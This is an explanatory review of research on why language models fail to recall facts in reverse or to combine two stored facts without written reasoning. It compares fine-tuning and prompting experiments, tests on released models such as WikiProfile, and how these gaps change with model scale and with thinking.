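GPT-4 could reverse a statement if the statement was in its prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same data. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the celebrity sentences or put all the sentences in its prompt, then had it choose among four names. Without either, the model was right about a quarter of the time, as it would be by guessing. It was almost always right with the sentences in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning.

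A score near zero is worse than guessing. The fine-tuned model scored this low because it always favored names that had followed a description in training, whichever description the question gave. This may also explain why the wrong names scored slightly higher in the GPT-3 experiment, if some of them belonged to facts taught with the description first. A general gain for those names could then have hidden a small gain for the correct one. The flat results across sizes therefore rule out a useful reverse link at any size, but perhaps not a very weak one.

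Lampinen and colleagues also used the prompt to improve the training data. They had a model read the training documents and write rephrasings, reversals and inferences that linked documents, then added these texts to the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on reversals rose to about the level the model reached with the facts in its prompt, and accuracy on some other tests exceeded that level. The model could evidently reverse a statement, but fine-tuning on the original sentences did not lead it to do so. Adding such model-written text to training data could therefore reduce the failure even without new facts, because it would supply reversed statements that the original text lacks.

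Models were also somewhat better at reversing facts that formed a connected body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaced its nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. They fine-tuned a model on 2,200 short articles about these categories, which stated, for example, that gruds (dogs) are a type of abmes (mammals). The model then had some above-chance success on reversals, though much less than when the articles were in its prompt. The researchers suggest that other sentences supported the reversed conclusion by association. A model that has read that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings has a second way to infer that eagles are birds. Real knowledge is more like this hierarchy than like a list of unrelated celebrities, so the celebrity experiments may overstate the problem for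 well-documented subjects. They may be more accurate for obscure people, about whom little else is written. When the training text gave only a category's parent and no other facts about it, the model struggled to draw the consequences even with the text in its prompt.

### Training on both orders

Zhu, Liu and colleagues used invented families to show that a model can learn what "father" and "son" mean and still fail when a question reverses the order of names. They also tested how much text a model needs to learn those meanings. The training text stated each family's kinship facts in both directions. The researchers then gave models prompts with new names, such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of", to complete. A 12-layer model trained on 2,000 families almost never gave the right name. One trained on 10,000 families succeeded 95% of the time if the text described each family in ten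 versions, but only 13.5% of the time if it described each family once. A pretrained GPT-2 model also improved with more families when it continued training on them, scoring 6% at the start, 38% after 30,000 families and 99% after 50,000.

The amount and variety of text mattered more here than model size, as a model with only three layers reached about 85%. A harder rule, that the father of a father is a grandfather, needed more text. Accuracy on it was near zero after 50,000 families and 48% after 100,000. But learning these rules did not make stored kinship facts retrievable starting from the other relative, whatever the number of families.

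Stating a fact in both orders did nearly close the gap, as with the job facts mentioned earlier. Job and kinship facts also differ in other ways, so comparing them does not fully isolate the effect of stating both orders. The researchers also trained a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, on the kinship facts, and its forward and reverse scores were nearly the same. They regard their diffusion training as immature and draw only a qualitative conclusion from it. Most of their results come from single training runs.

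Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether seeing many facts in both orders teaches a model to reverse the remaining ones. They used an artificial set of 20,000 facts linking 1,000 items. The training text gave 19,800 facts in both directions and the other 200 in one direction only. A model trained from scratch by next-token prediction still scored near 0% on the reverses of those 200. This agrees with what Zhu, Huang and colleagues proved for a simpler model. Text in both orders therefore seems to help only with the facts it covers.

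### Training a model to predict the first item

Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked at why training with hidden words helps by comparing two methods. In the first, a model reads the text on both sides of a gap and fills it in. They used BERT-Large, an older Google model with 340 million parameters, except on the artificial facts, for which they trained a small model from scratch. The second method suits ordinary left-to-right models. Each training example contains a copy of the sentence with some words blanked out, followed by the full sentence, and only the full sentence counts towards the loss. If the copy hides "Daphne Barrington", the model reads the description before it has to predict her name. Training therefore rewards a high probability for the name given the description, which is the term that ordinary next-token prediction leaves out. The left-to-right model was Gemma 3 with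 4 billion parameters, again except on the artificial facts.

| Facts | Filling gaps with text on both sides | Blanked copy, then full sentence | Either method, never hiding the first item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts, small models trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The figures show accuracy on reverse questions about facts that appeared in only one order in training. Ordinary next-token prediction gave near-0% accuracy on all three sets. BERT-Large did much better than Gemma, although it has less than a tenth as many parameters. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why, but size clearly did not determine the result.

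The last column shows that accuracy went back to 0% when training never hid the item that came first in the sentence, even though the model still had to predict the relation and the second item. Hiding the first item at least some of the time was nearly enough for the left-to-right method, but gap-filling models succeeded reliably only if training hid both the first and the second item. A reverse question requires the first item as its answer, so this evidence suggests that a model learns the reverse direction when it is trained on that direction directly and doesn't derive it from the forward direction.

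The internal measurements that led Coda-Forno and colleagues to infer two separate entries fit that interpretation, and they differed between the two methods. In the left-to-right model, a linear classifier could not tell the change in internal state between a fact and its reverse from the change between two unrelated facts. In the gap-filling model, the classifier mainly confused the change between a fact and its reverse with the change between two facts about the same item, so that model seems to organise its memory partly around items.

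But a fact's forward and reverse states must be some distance apart, because the model is about to output one item in the forward case and the other in the reverse case. The states might be far apart at that point even if the model had a single store that it could read in both directions. In the ablation, reverse accuracy fell to zero when training never asked for the first item. This is stronger evidence that the model learns the two directions separately than the distances are that it stores them separately.

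In contrast, *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained from scratch on artificial networks of relations could infer reverse facts never stated in training. These models had developed a bilinear structure, in which a relation acts like a matrix connecting the vectors of two items, so the same matrix can in principle serve both directions. Models without this structure failed to infer the reverse facts. The failure therefore depends on how a model encodes knowledge, which agrees with Ma and colleagues' finding that training can produce reverse links under some conditions. It's not clear why this structure appeared here when Coda-Forno and colleagues' model, which also learned a dense network of relations from scratch, scored near zero. Neither experiment establishes which outcome is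 more typical of models trained on ordinary text.

### Two invented facts and one question

Invented facts are even more useful for two-hop questions, where shortcuts are hard to exclude from real data. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, researchers fine-tuned four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on 693 invented chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 chains, the training data included both single facts and a two-hop question such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with both a direct answer and a reasoned one, to teach the models how to combine facts. For the other 243, the models were trained only on the single facts and then tested on the two-hop question.

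All four models recalled the single facts. They did well on the test questions when they could write out their reasoning, but no better than chance when they had to answer directly. In the two open models, the correct city had not become more likely. Throughout training, the loss on the correct answers was about the same as the loss on answers shuffled at random among the questions.

The researchers tried two repairs suggested by theory. If the only problem were that the second fact sometimes sits in too low a layer, about half the answers should have been right. To put the facts in the right order, they trained the first fact of each chain in the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second in higher ones. The loss fell slightly but stayed near chance level. They also added a training signal that pushed the model's internal state to resemble the bridge entity just after the words that described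 it. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones. So the layer problem may be real, but correcting it is not enough.

What mattered more was how the model had met the two facts:

| Source of the two facts | Direct two-hop answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, in separate documents | Chance level |
| Fine-tuning, in the same document | Above chance |
| The prompt, mixed with ten other chains | Above chance |
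| First fact from fine-tuning, second from pretraining | About 20% correct |

Success with both facts in one document is hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that the model may learn a shortcut from the first person's name directly to the city, because the two occur together. The last row is better evidence that the model combines facts. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented first facts, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, and relied on the model already knowing who created Scala. No text connects Nadia with Scala's creator, so memorisation could not help. The model knew more than 99% of the first facts and about 65% of the second ones, so it knew both facts for about 64% of the questions. If all its correct answers came from those questions, it combined the facts in roughly 31% of them, a compositionality gap of about 69%.

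The researchers could not explain why a fact from pretraining combines so much better than one from fine-tuning. One possibility, based on the theory of second copies, is that ordinary text had already used facts about Scala as the second step of a longer chain, but had never used the invented birthplace that way. Another is that fine-tuning stores the first fact in a form that the second step cannot easily use. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* supports this second explanation. In that study, researchers taught Qwen3-4B an invented relation, a person's holiday destination, and then inserted a representation of the destination into the model. Inserting it in layers 8 to 16 raised success on the second step from 10% to 80%, but inserting it from layer 24 onwards gave at most 17%. Training the model to store the fact in a form similar to the representation it produces when reading the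 destination raised success on questions in ordinary language from 47% to 82%.

Either way, experiments on fine-tuned facts understate how well a model can use knowledge it acquired over a long pretraining. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a study of released models, also warns that models are much less successful at combining fine-tuned facts. The failure in the first row of the table is therefore a poor guide to how often a large model fails on real two-hop questions, but it is still good evidence that a model can know two facts, state both, and be unable to combine them without writing out the intermediate steps.

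### Who gets combined

Long training alone does not remove the problem. Karmim and colleagues trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. The baseline text contained only 60 million distinct tokens, and the models trained on it for the equivalent of about 650 passes. The models then answered questions about people who had never appeared in a two-hop sentence in the training text.

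| Parameters | Single facts | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 93% | 1% | 1% |
| 354 million | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| 774 million | 94% | 1% | 1% |

The models had more than enough room for the facts, so lack of space does not explain these scores. Even at a generous 20 bits per fact, storing eight facts about each of 100,000 people would take 16 million bits, not counting the names. Transformers can memorise about 2 bits per parameter, so the smallest model has room for about 248 million bits, enough for some 15 copies of every fact. The researchers expect the result to hold for larger models too, because extra parameters would add room that isn't needed to store the facts. However, the experiment covers only a sixfold range of model sizes.

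Karmim and colleagues then added two-hop text, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", for half of the people. They tried nine formats, including sentences that name the friend and structured lists of relations. With the best mixture, the 124-million-parameter model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people in this half who were left out of the later fine-tuning on questions. For the other half, accuracy was 1% or 2% in every format. A Llama-style network of the same size showed the same pattern.

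The 76% may not reflect much combining of facts, because the training text for these people contained two-hop statements. A model could answer "Where was Marcus Halloway's friend born?" by recalling a sentence that already gave the city. Two results support this explanation. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1% even for people in the favored half. And sentences that named the friend, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", gave only 2% accuracy by themselves, whereas sentences that left the name out gave 54%. The researchers conclude that the models learned associations for particular people and no general method of combining facts. The extra text also took up 70% of each training batch and lowered single-fact accuracy for people outside the favored half to as little as 37%.

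If models must be trained on a two-hop sentence about each person, two-hop questions about obscure people will remain hard for models of any size. But the experiment uses only two linking relations and short template texts. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that naturally appear close together in long documents could have the same effect as two-hop sentences.

### Practice, delay and repeated layers

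Zhang and colleagues tested a model on two-hop combinations that never appeared in training, so it could not simply recall a sentence it had seen. Their artificial world had 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, written as strings of symbols. The model saw 5% of the facts only individually. They combined the other 95% into 273,600 two-hop training examples, about 38% of all the possible combinations of those facts. Each of those facts was the second step in 7.2 examples on average, which is a lot compared with ordinary text.

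An 8-layer model soon answered all its training examples correctly but failed on new combinations of the same facts. Accuracy on the new combinations began to rise only after much more training, and eventually reached 100%. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking. Researchers who stopped training once the model had learned its examples would have concluded that it could not combine facts. Later still, the model improved on questions whose first fact it had never practised, but it never learned to handle questions whose second fact it had not practised.

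Success on the swap test described earlier rose in the same order. It rose first for practised facts, and later for unpractised facts, as the model improved on questions that start with one. This timing alone does not prove that a shared representation of the bridge entity makes the first step transferable.

The evidence for the second step is closer to causal. On single facts, a linear map reproduced almost everything the upper layers did, which supports the earlier account that those layers mainly convert an answer into output. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers on the unpractised facts, with internal representations instead of words as input and no two-hop examples. Accuracy on the questions that had always failed rose substantially, so the upper layers could learn to look up those facts without two-hop examples.

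Zhang and colleagues' looped model, whose lower and upper halves share the same weights, does not need that extra training.

| Facts practised in two-hop training | Standard model | Looped model, symbols | Looped model, text from Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | About 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second only | Improves late in training | 97% | 98% |
| First only | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Neither | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

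These figures are for GPT-style networks. A looped Llama-style network scored lower on symbols when neither fact had been practised (54%) and about the same on the Wikidata text (62%). In the looped model, the representation of a bridge entity also came to resemble the one the model normally forms from that entity's name. Their cosine similarity (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation) was 0.81, against about zero in the standard model. This is one of the few results in which changing the network but not the text produced something like a single store for both steps.

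It may not hold up under more realistic training, however. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that experiments of this kind train a model to predict only the final answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. Their test is also harder. Zhang and colleagues had withheld individual facts from two-hop training, but each entity had 20 facts, so almost every bridge entity still appeared in some two-hop example. Zhang and Chen withheld the bridge entities themselves. On their data, both a looped transformer and a standard one answered almost none of the test questions correctly.

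They then built a looped model that passes the bridge entity to the second pass in the same form as an input word. Two of its three variants answered these questions almost perfectly when training rewarded only the answer. When training rewarded every token, accuracy rose and then fell. The decline came from the second step, although the model could still recall both facts separately. The architecture therefore makes a single store possible, but rewarding every token, as pretraining does, does not seem to keep the model using it. If the decline also occurred at scale, longer training on the same text could make knowledge less integrated in this respect.

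### What happens at larger sizes

Putting the size comparisons side by side shows how little direct evidence there is about models as large as the current leading systems.

| Experiment | Sizes compared | Effect of size on the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities, reverse questions | 350 million to 175 billion parameters | None detectable |
| Reversed instructions | 7 to 30 billion | None; below 7% throughout |
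| Invented couples, facts in separate documents | 7 and 8 billion, plus GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o (sizes undisclosed) | None; chance level throughout |
| Invented people, training from scratch | 124 to 774 million | None; 1% throughout |

The first three rows test whether a larger pretrained model makes better use of a few new facts. Larger models start fine-tuning with more knowledge and skill, but they still did not connect the new facts. However, these experiments did not give the larger models more text about the invented people, and most of the theories predict that the gains from scale come from more text. Only the last row varies model size throughout training, and it also holds the text fixed. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* therefore leaves open how the ability to combine facts changes with size.

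*The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models became able to recognise a fact and to recall it at different points in training, in the same order across model families and sizes. Larger models may therefore pass through the same stages, with some facts at any given time in the intermediate stage, where the model has only one of the two abilities.

Two sets of experiments put the facts in the prompt, so they test whether models can combine facts without also testing whether they can store them. In the pretraining runs in Allen-Zhu's *Part 4.2*, a seven-sentence prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. Guessing gives 33% accuracy. The largest transformers, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most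 of that advantage. No smaller model reliably beat guessing.

*ImplicitHop* (2026) tested released models of 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The prompt described a chain of real facts under invented names, together with 16 decoy chains, and the models had to answer directly. Three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, correctly answered at least 94% of questions of up to three hops. This is far better than the 8-billion-parameter models did on two hops, although the released models have also had much more training of other kinds. At six hops, Kimi was right 29% of the time and the other two did no better than chance. But when asked to find an item two links away in an artificial network, the same three models were right only 9% to 40% of the time, compared with at least 99% for a direct neighbor. The 12 other models followed the same pattern despite their range of sizes.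 All three large models also did much worse on chains of facts that they had to recall from memory, even though they knew every fact in them.

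## Tests of released models: recalling a fact in both directions

The training text of a released model probably states many facts in both orders, so tests on real facts can't show whether a model worked out a reverse answer from forward sentences alone. They do show how often models still fail to recall facts in reverse after ordinary training at large scale.

### Celebrities and their parents

In 2023 Berglund and colleagues followed their invented-celebrity experiments with a test about real people. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given each parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity in only 33% of the pairs. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but did not name Cruise when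 asked for her son.

The 79% is a share of all the parents, while the 33% is a share of only the pairs GPT-4 had already answered correctly in the forward direction. Selecting facts that a model gets right in one direction makes the other direction look worse, even if both are equally hard. However, the scoring favored the reverse questions. GPT-4 had ten tries at each and needed only one success, because a parent may have several children and the model might name a sibling first. Its average success rate on a single try was 28%.

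Berglund and colleagues also worried that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals. They repeated the test on Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such training, and these models were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Slight changes to the prompt could raise the scores. The team called its conclusions tentative because it did not know what text the models had been trained on. It suspected that sentences such as "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" are rare.

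A comment on the discussion site LessWrong, *How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse*, recommends testing with minor celebrities whose surnames differ from their parents', since a shared surname gives away part of the answer. Someone in the same discussion suggested asking one group of people for Tom Cruise's mother and another group for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This would show whether people also find one question harder than the other, a baseline that the celebrity test lacks.

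### How WikiProfile separates encoding from recall

Calderon and colleagues built a broader test, WikiProfile, which covers 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro selected names, dates and other details that the preceding text implied but did not state. It then wrote the questions and checked them with web searches. If any question about a fact had more than one possible answer, the researchers dropped the fact.

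One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. One encoding prompt asks the model to continue the article from just before Paterson's name, and the other asks a question about the bassist at the same point in the article. Two forward questions ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions ask for the band. Each of these four questions also has a multiple-choice version with four options, so there are ten prompts per fact.

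The researchers gave these prompts to 13 models with and without thinking, eight times each, and collected about 4.5 million answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. A second grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample.

A model counts as having encoded a fact if it succeeds on either encoding prompt, because failing one is weak evidence that it hasn't. A model asked to continue the article might write something true that leaves Paterson out. But the article so far doesn't contain his name, so a model that produces it has almost certainly drawn it from its weights. The researchers switch thinking off for these prompts so that a model cannot work the name out from other facts. To count as knowing the fact, a model must answer all four questions correctly, because the aim is to find out whether it can use the fact however someone asks about it.

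The two rules alone create some gap between the share of facts a model encodes and the share it knows. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each prompt would count as encoding 99% of the facts but knowing only 66%. If its answers to the two wordings always agreed, the figures would be 90% and 81%. GPT-5 encodes 95% of the facts and knows 62% without thinking. Part of its gap therefore comes from ordinary unreliability, which a strict rule magnifies. Overall success barely depended on the wording, so the direction of the question and the obscurity of the fact are more likely to be systematic causes.

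### What larger models gain

Google's Gemma 3 family shows the effect of size most clearly. The table groups facts by what each model can do with them. The rows omit facts that a model had not encoded and answered only by thinking, which make up at most 1% of the total.

| | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | 85% | 57% | 35% | 23% |
| Encoded, recalled directly | 1% | 10% | 24% | 36% |
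| Encoded, recalled only with thinking | 0.5% | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| Encoded, not recalled even with thinking | 13% | 29% | 33% | 32% |
| Share of encoded facts recalled directly | 6% | 24% | 37% | 47% |

Encoding failures fall by almost three quarters from the smallest model to the largest, while recall failures more than double. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling increases what a model stores but does not necessarily improve what it can access.

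The last row, calculated from the others, complicates that conclusion. A model can fail to recall only facts it has encoded, so the 1-billion-parameter model, which has encoded very few, can have few such failures. The largest model recalls almost eight times as large a share of its encoded facts as the smallest. Recall also improves for both popular and rare facts. From 4 to 27 billion parameters, direct recall of encoded facts rises from 33% to 57% in the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and from 18% to 33% in the least visited fifth. Access to encoded facts therefore improves with scale within this family, although it starts very low and lags behind encoding.

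Two of the strongest models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encode 95% to 98% of the facts in WikiProfile, yet they fail to recall 26% to 34% of them directly and 11% to 12% even with thinking. Calderon and colleagues infer that future gains in factual accuracy will depend less on scaling than on better use of what models already store. Their evidence covers only facts from the openings of encyclopedia articles, which developers probably include in training and may repeat, and the researchers warn that their findings may not extend to other sources. Obscure local archives, for example, might still contain many facts that larger models could usefully encode.

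The gap in recall between popular and rare facts does not appear to shrink in stronger models. Among encoded facts, it is 15 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, 23 for the 12-billion one and 24 for the 27-billion one, and between 19 and 26 points for all nine proprietary models. The gap in encoding, however, shrinks from 23 points in the largest Gemma model to under 4 in Gemini 3 Pro. Strong models have therefore usually stored rare facts but are much less likely to recall them than popular ones.

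*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports a similar rise in plain factual recall for 31 open models. In the Pythia family, the model with 160 million parameters recalled 13% of the facts and the one with 12 billion recalled 53%. Alibaba's Qwen3 base models went from 28% at 0.6 billion parameters to 64% at 14 billion. The developers trained every Pythia model on the same text, so the number of parameters alone must explain the difference between them. The comparison does not separate encoding from recall, though, so the gain could have come from either.

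### The reversal gap, model by model

The next table shows the share of encoded facts that each model recalled in each direction when answering directly. A fact counted as recalled in a direction only if the model answered both wordings correctly. The gap is the forward score minus the reverse score, in percentage points, and the last column shows the gap when models could think.

| Model | Forward | Reverse | Gap | Gap with thinking |
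|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 35.4% | 16.0% | 19.3 | 27.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 37.0% | 17.4 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.6% | 53.2% | 11.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.6% | 62.8% | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.2% | 62.8% | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 77.4% | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 64.7% | 10.6 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | 83.0% | 74.0% | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.9% | 71.8% | 9.1 | 5.1 |
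| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0% | 66.5% | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0% | 76.8% | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | 83.0% | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 81.2% | 5.7 | 2.0 |

Every model recalls facts less well in reverse, but none comes close to the total failure that researchers find when they teach models invented facts in only one order. Models must learn much of the reverse direction from ordinary training text, which either states facts both ways or surrounds them with related material.

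The encoding prompts have the same answer as the forward questions, so analyzing only encoded facts could favor the forward direction. Calderon and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis on all facts and by comparing only questions with the same type of answer, such as a person or a place. Reverse questions remained harder in both checks.

GPT-5 recalls about 65% of its encoded facts in both directions. Its published forward and reverse scores imply that it recalls about 18% only forwards, 9% only in reverse and 8% in neither direction. If success in one direction were independent of success in the other, it would recall 61% in both, so success on a forward question is a rather weak guide to success on its reverse. About a third of the facts recalled in only one direction are recalled only in reverse, which a strict one-way memory would not produce. The pattern looks more like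 two partly separate chances to retrieve each fact, with the forward one more likely to succeed. This would fit the two separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues inferred from smaller models.

### Recognising the answer and producing it

When models choose from four options, the reverse penalty mostly disappears.

| Model | Forward, no options | Forward, four options | Reverse, no options | Reverse, four options |
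|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 35.4% | 39.9% | 16.0% | 33.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.6% | 78.8% | 62.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 85.1% | 77.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | 83.0% | 86.0% | 74.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 97.4% | 81.2% | 95.1% |

Nine of the 13 models score higher on reverse than on forward multiple-choice questions. Calderon and colleagues describe the other four as similar, although Gemma 3 1B is 6.5 points worse in reverse and Gemini 2.5 Pro is 3.9 points worse. They argue that a model with no link between the two items in the reverse direction should do poorly in any question format. Because the tested models can recognise the band but not name it, Calderon and colleagues conclude that the link exists and the models fail to retrieve it. In an August 2026 summary, they wrote, "The reversal curse is a recall problem." They compare the pattern to human memory, in which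 people often know that they would recognise a name they cannot recall.

A model can recognize the right answer without a two-way link. Once "Love and Money" is among the options, it can recall the band's bassist and check whether he is Bobby Paterson, which requires no link from Paterson to the band. Someone with an ordinary phone book can likewise match a number to one of four names by looking up each name. The multiple-choice results therefore show that the fact is somewhere in the weights, and rule out the idea that models fail reverse questions because they never learned it. The results are equally compatible with the fact being stored in one direction or in both.

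The options may also be easier to choose between in reverse questions. Random guessing explains little, since it would get most of a model's eight tries right on only about 3% of questions. Eliminating wrong options could explain more. The wrong answers to the forward question about Love and Money include James Grant and Stuart Kerr, who formed the band with Paterson. The wrong answers to the reverse question include Friends Again, which the question already gives as the musicians' previous band, so a model can rule it out without knowing anything about them. This is only one example, but the scores suggest that elimination helps on other reverse questions too. For GPT-4.1, providing options makes no difference on forward questions but adds almost 15 points on reverse ones. If recognizing an answer were simply easier than producing one, the options should have helped in both directions.

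After Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts stated in one order, it almost always chose the wrong name from four on reverse questions. Success with real facts may therefore depend on training text that states some of them both ways. A cleaner test would use facts that appear in only one order in the training text, with wrong options of matched difficulty. That requires a model whose full training data researchers can search.

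Forward and reverse questions may differ in difficulty even without answer options. The forward answer for a Wikipedia fact may be a date, a number or a place, while the reverse answer is usually the article's subject. Comparing questions with the same type of answer removes part of this difference, but a question about a well-known bassist and one about an obscure band can differ in difficulty even though both ask for a name. Such differences could account for part of GPT-5's 9-point gap, and no one has measured how people who know the facts would do in each direction.

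### What thinking recovers

With thinking, the gap falls from 9.0 points to 2.0 for GPT-5 and from 5.7 to 2.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures count a fact as recalled if the model gets it right either with or without thinking, so they slightly overstate what the model would recall with thinking always on.

Thinking appears to help recall about equally in both directions. It recovers 73% of GPT-5's failures on reverse questions and 71% of its failures on forward ones, and about 65% of each for Gemini 3 Pro. Calderon and colleagues say that thinking targets the weaknesses of direct recall, because GPT-5 gains 19 points on reverse questions and only 12 on forward ones, but GPT-5 also had more reverse failures to recover. The gap between the two directions seems to close because few failures of either kind remain. Thinking recovers a smaller share of failures on rare facts than on popular ones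 (52% versus 65% for Gemini 3 Pro).

Thinking could help a model answer a question about a simple fact, such as where a band played, in at least three ways. It could make the answers more varied, so that one of the eight tries is more likely to be correct. It could let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it could help the model find a fact it has already encoded. Calderon and colleagues favor the last explanation for models trained to think. Thinking makes these models correct more consistently, which more varied answers would not do. It also recovers 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This comparison doesn't rule out inference, because a model that has not encoded a fact probably lacks related facts too.

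The Gemma models, which Google did not train to think in this way, behaved differently. When the researchers prompted the three larger ones to reason step by step, the models produced at least one correct answer to more questions but gave correct answers less consistently. Their reversal gaps barely changed, and the smallest model's gap grew by 8 points. The benefit of thinking therefore seems to depend on training as well as extra computation, although the model families also differ in size and data.

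*Thinking to Recall* (2026) describes two ways that thinking improves answers to simple questions. Producing extra tokens gives a model more steps in which to compute, regardless of their content, and writing down related facts can help it recall the one it needs. A model asked which band first played at the Boardwalk might list Manchester bands of the period and check each one, which turns a reverse question into several forward ones. Nobody has tested whether models close the reversal gap in this way. If they do, thinking lets them use the fact in both directions even though they can directly recall it in only one.

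*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not use their best reasoning for recall unless prompted. Telling GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to think step by step raised its recall by 1.1 points on one set of trivia questions and 1.3 points on another. Rewarding models for correct answers during training also improved their access to stored facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) studies the same kind of training for direct answers without written reasoning. Two models of equal size can therefore differ in recall because their developers trained them differently, which complicates comparisons across generations.

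### Does the gap shrink with size?

In the Gemma 3 family, the gap between forward and reverse scores narrows from 19.3 points at 1 billion parameters to 17.4, 11.5 and finally 9.8 at 27 billion. The reverse score also rises from 45% to 87% of the forward score, so by that measure recall becomes more symmetric. But the ratio of reverse failures to forward failures changes little. For every 100 forward questions it misses, the smallest model misses 130 reverse ones, and the three larger models miss 138, 132 and 136. The figure is 153 for GPT-5 and 144 for Gemini 3 Pro. Larger models fail less often in both directions, and the gap in points narrows mainly because there are fewer failures left. There is no sign in these results that scale reduces reverse failures proportionally faster than forward failures.

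The Gemma trend also combines the effects of more parameters and more training text. The gap fell most between 4 and 12 billion parameters, where the training text tripled. From 12 to 27 billion, where the text grew by only a sixth, the gap fell by 1.7 points. Each of those gaps was measured on roughly 1,400 to 1,600 encoded facts and has a sampling error of nearly 2 points, so the change could be chance. This pattern would be expected if the gains come mostly from text that states facts in both orders, but four models cannot establish that. Each model is also scored only on the facts it has encoded, which are about 14% of the facts for the 1-billion-parameter model, presumably the best known, and about 76% for the largest. A comparison on the facts that all four encode might show a steeper improvement.

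Proprietary models provide little evidence about the effect of scale because their developers have not published the models' sizes. The smaller versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 have slightly larger gaps than the full-sized versions, by 0.9, 1.6 and 0.1 points respectively. Gemini 2.5 is the exception, with a gap of 1.5 points for Flash and 8.2 for Pro. The gap has not consistently narrowed in newer generations. It fell from 8.2 to 5.7 points in Google's Pro models, but was 8.5, 9.0 and 9.1 points in successive OpenAI models from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also encodes and directly recalls fewer facts than GPT-5, so release date is a poor substitute for a measure of scale.

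Research from the second half of 2026 has not extended the comparison to newer leading models. The August summary by Calderon and colleagues covers the same 13 models, the newest about a year old. *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (2026), also from August, asks multiple-choice questions about pairs of inverse relations in both directions, but it tests only five small open models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B. Without a description of the relation, the best model scored under 40% even on forward questions, on a measure that weights every relation equally. These models are too weak to show how leading models behave. A full WikiProfile run on a leading model costs about $500, so expense is probably not why newer models have been left out.

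## Tests of released models: combining facts without written reasoning

A two-hop question draws on two stored facts, rather than the one that a reverse question draws on. Researchers have tested released models on two-hop questions since 2022. The early results suggested that scale did not help, but the models were small by today's standards and the tests did little to exclude shortcuts.

### Early comparisons of model size

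Ofir Press and colleagues, who coined the term "compositionality gap", tested several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 with questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. Larger versions did better on two-hop questions, but their accuracy on single questions rose faster, so the gap stayed roughly flat. Karmim and colleagues and *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) still cite this result as evidence that scale alone does not close the gap. But a flat gap can hide an improvement on the facts that every version knew, as in the earlier example of 1,000 questions.

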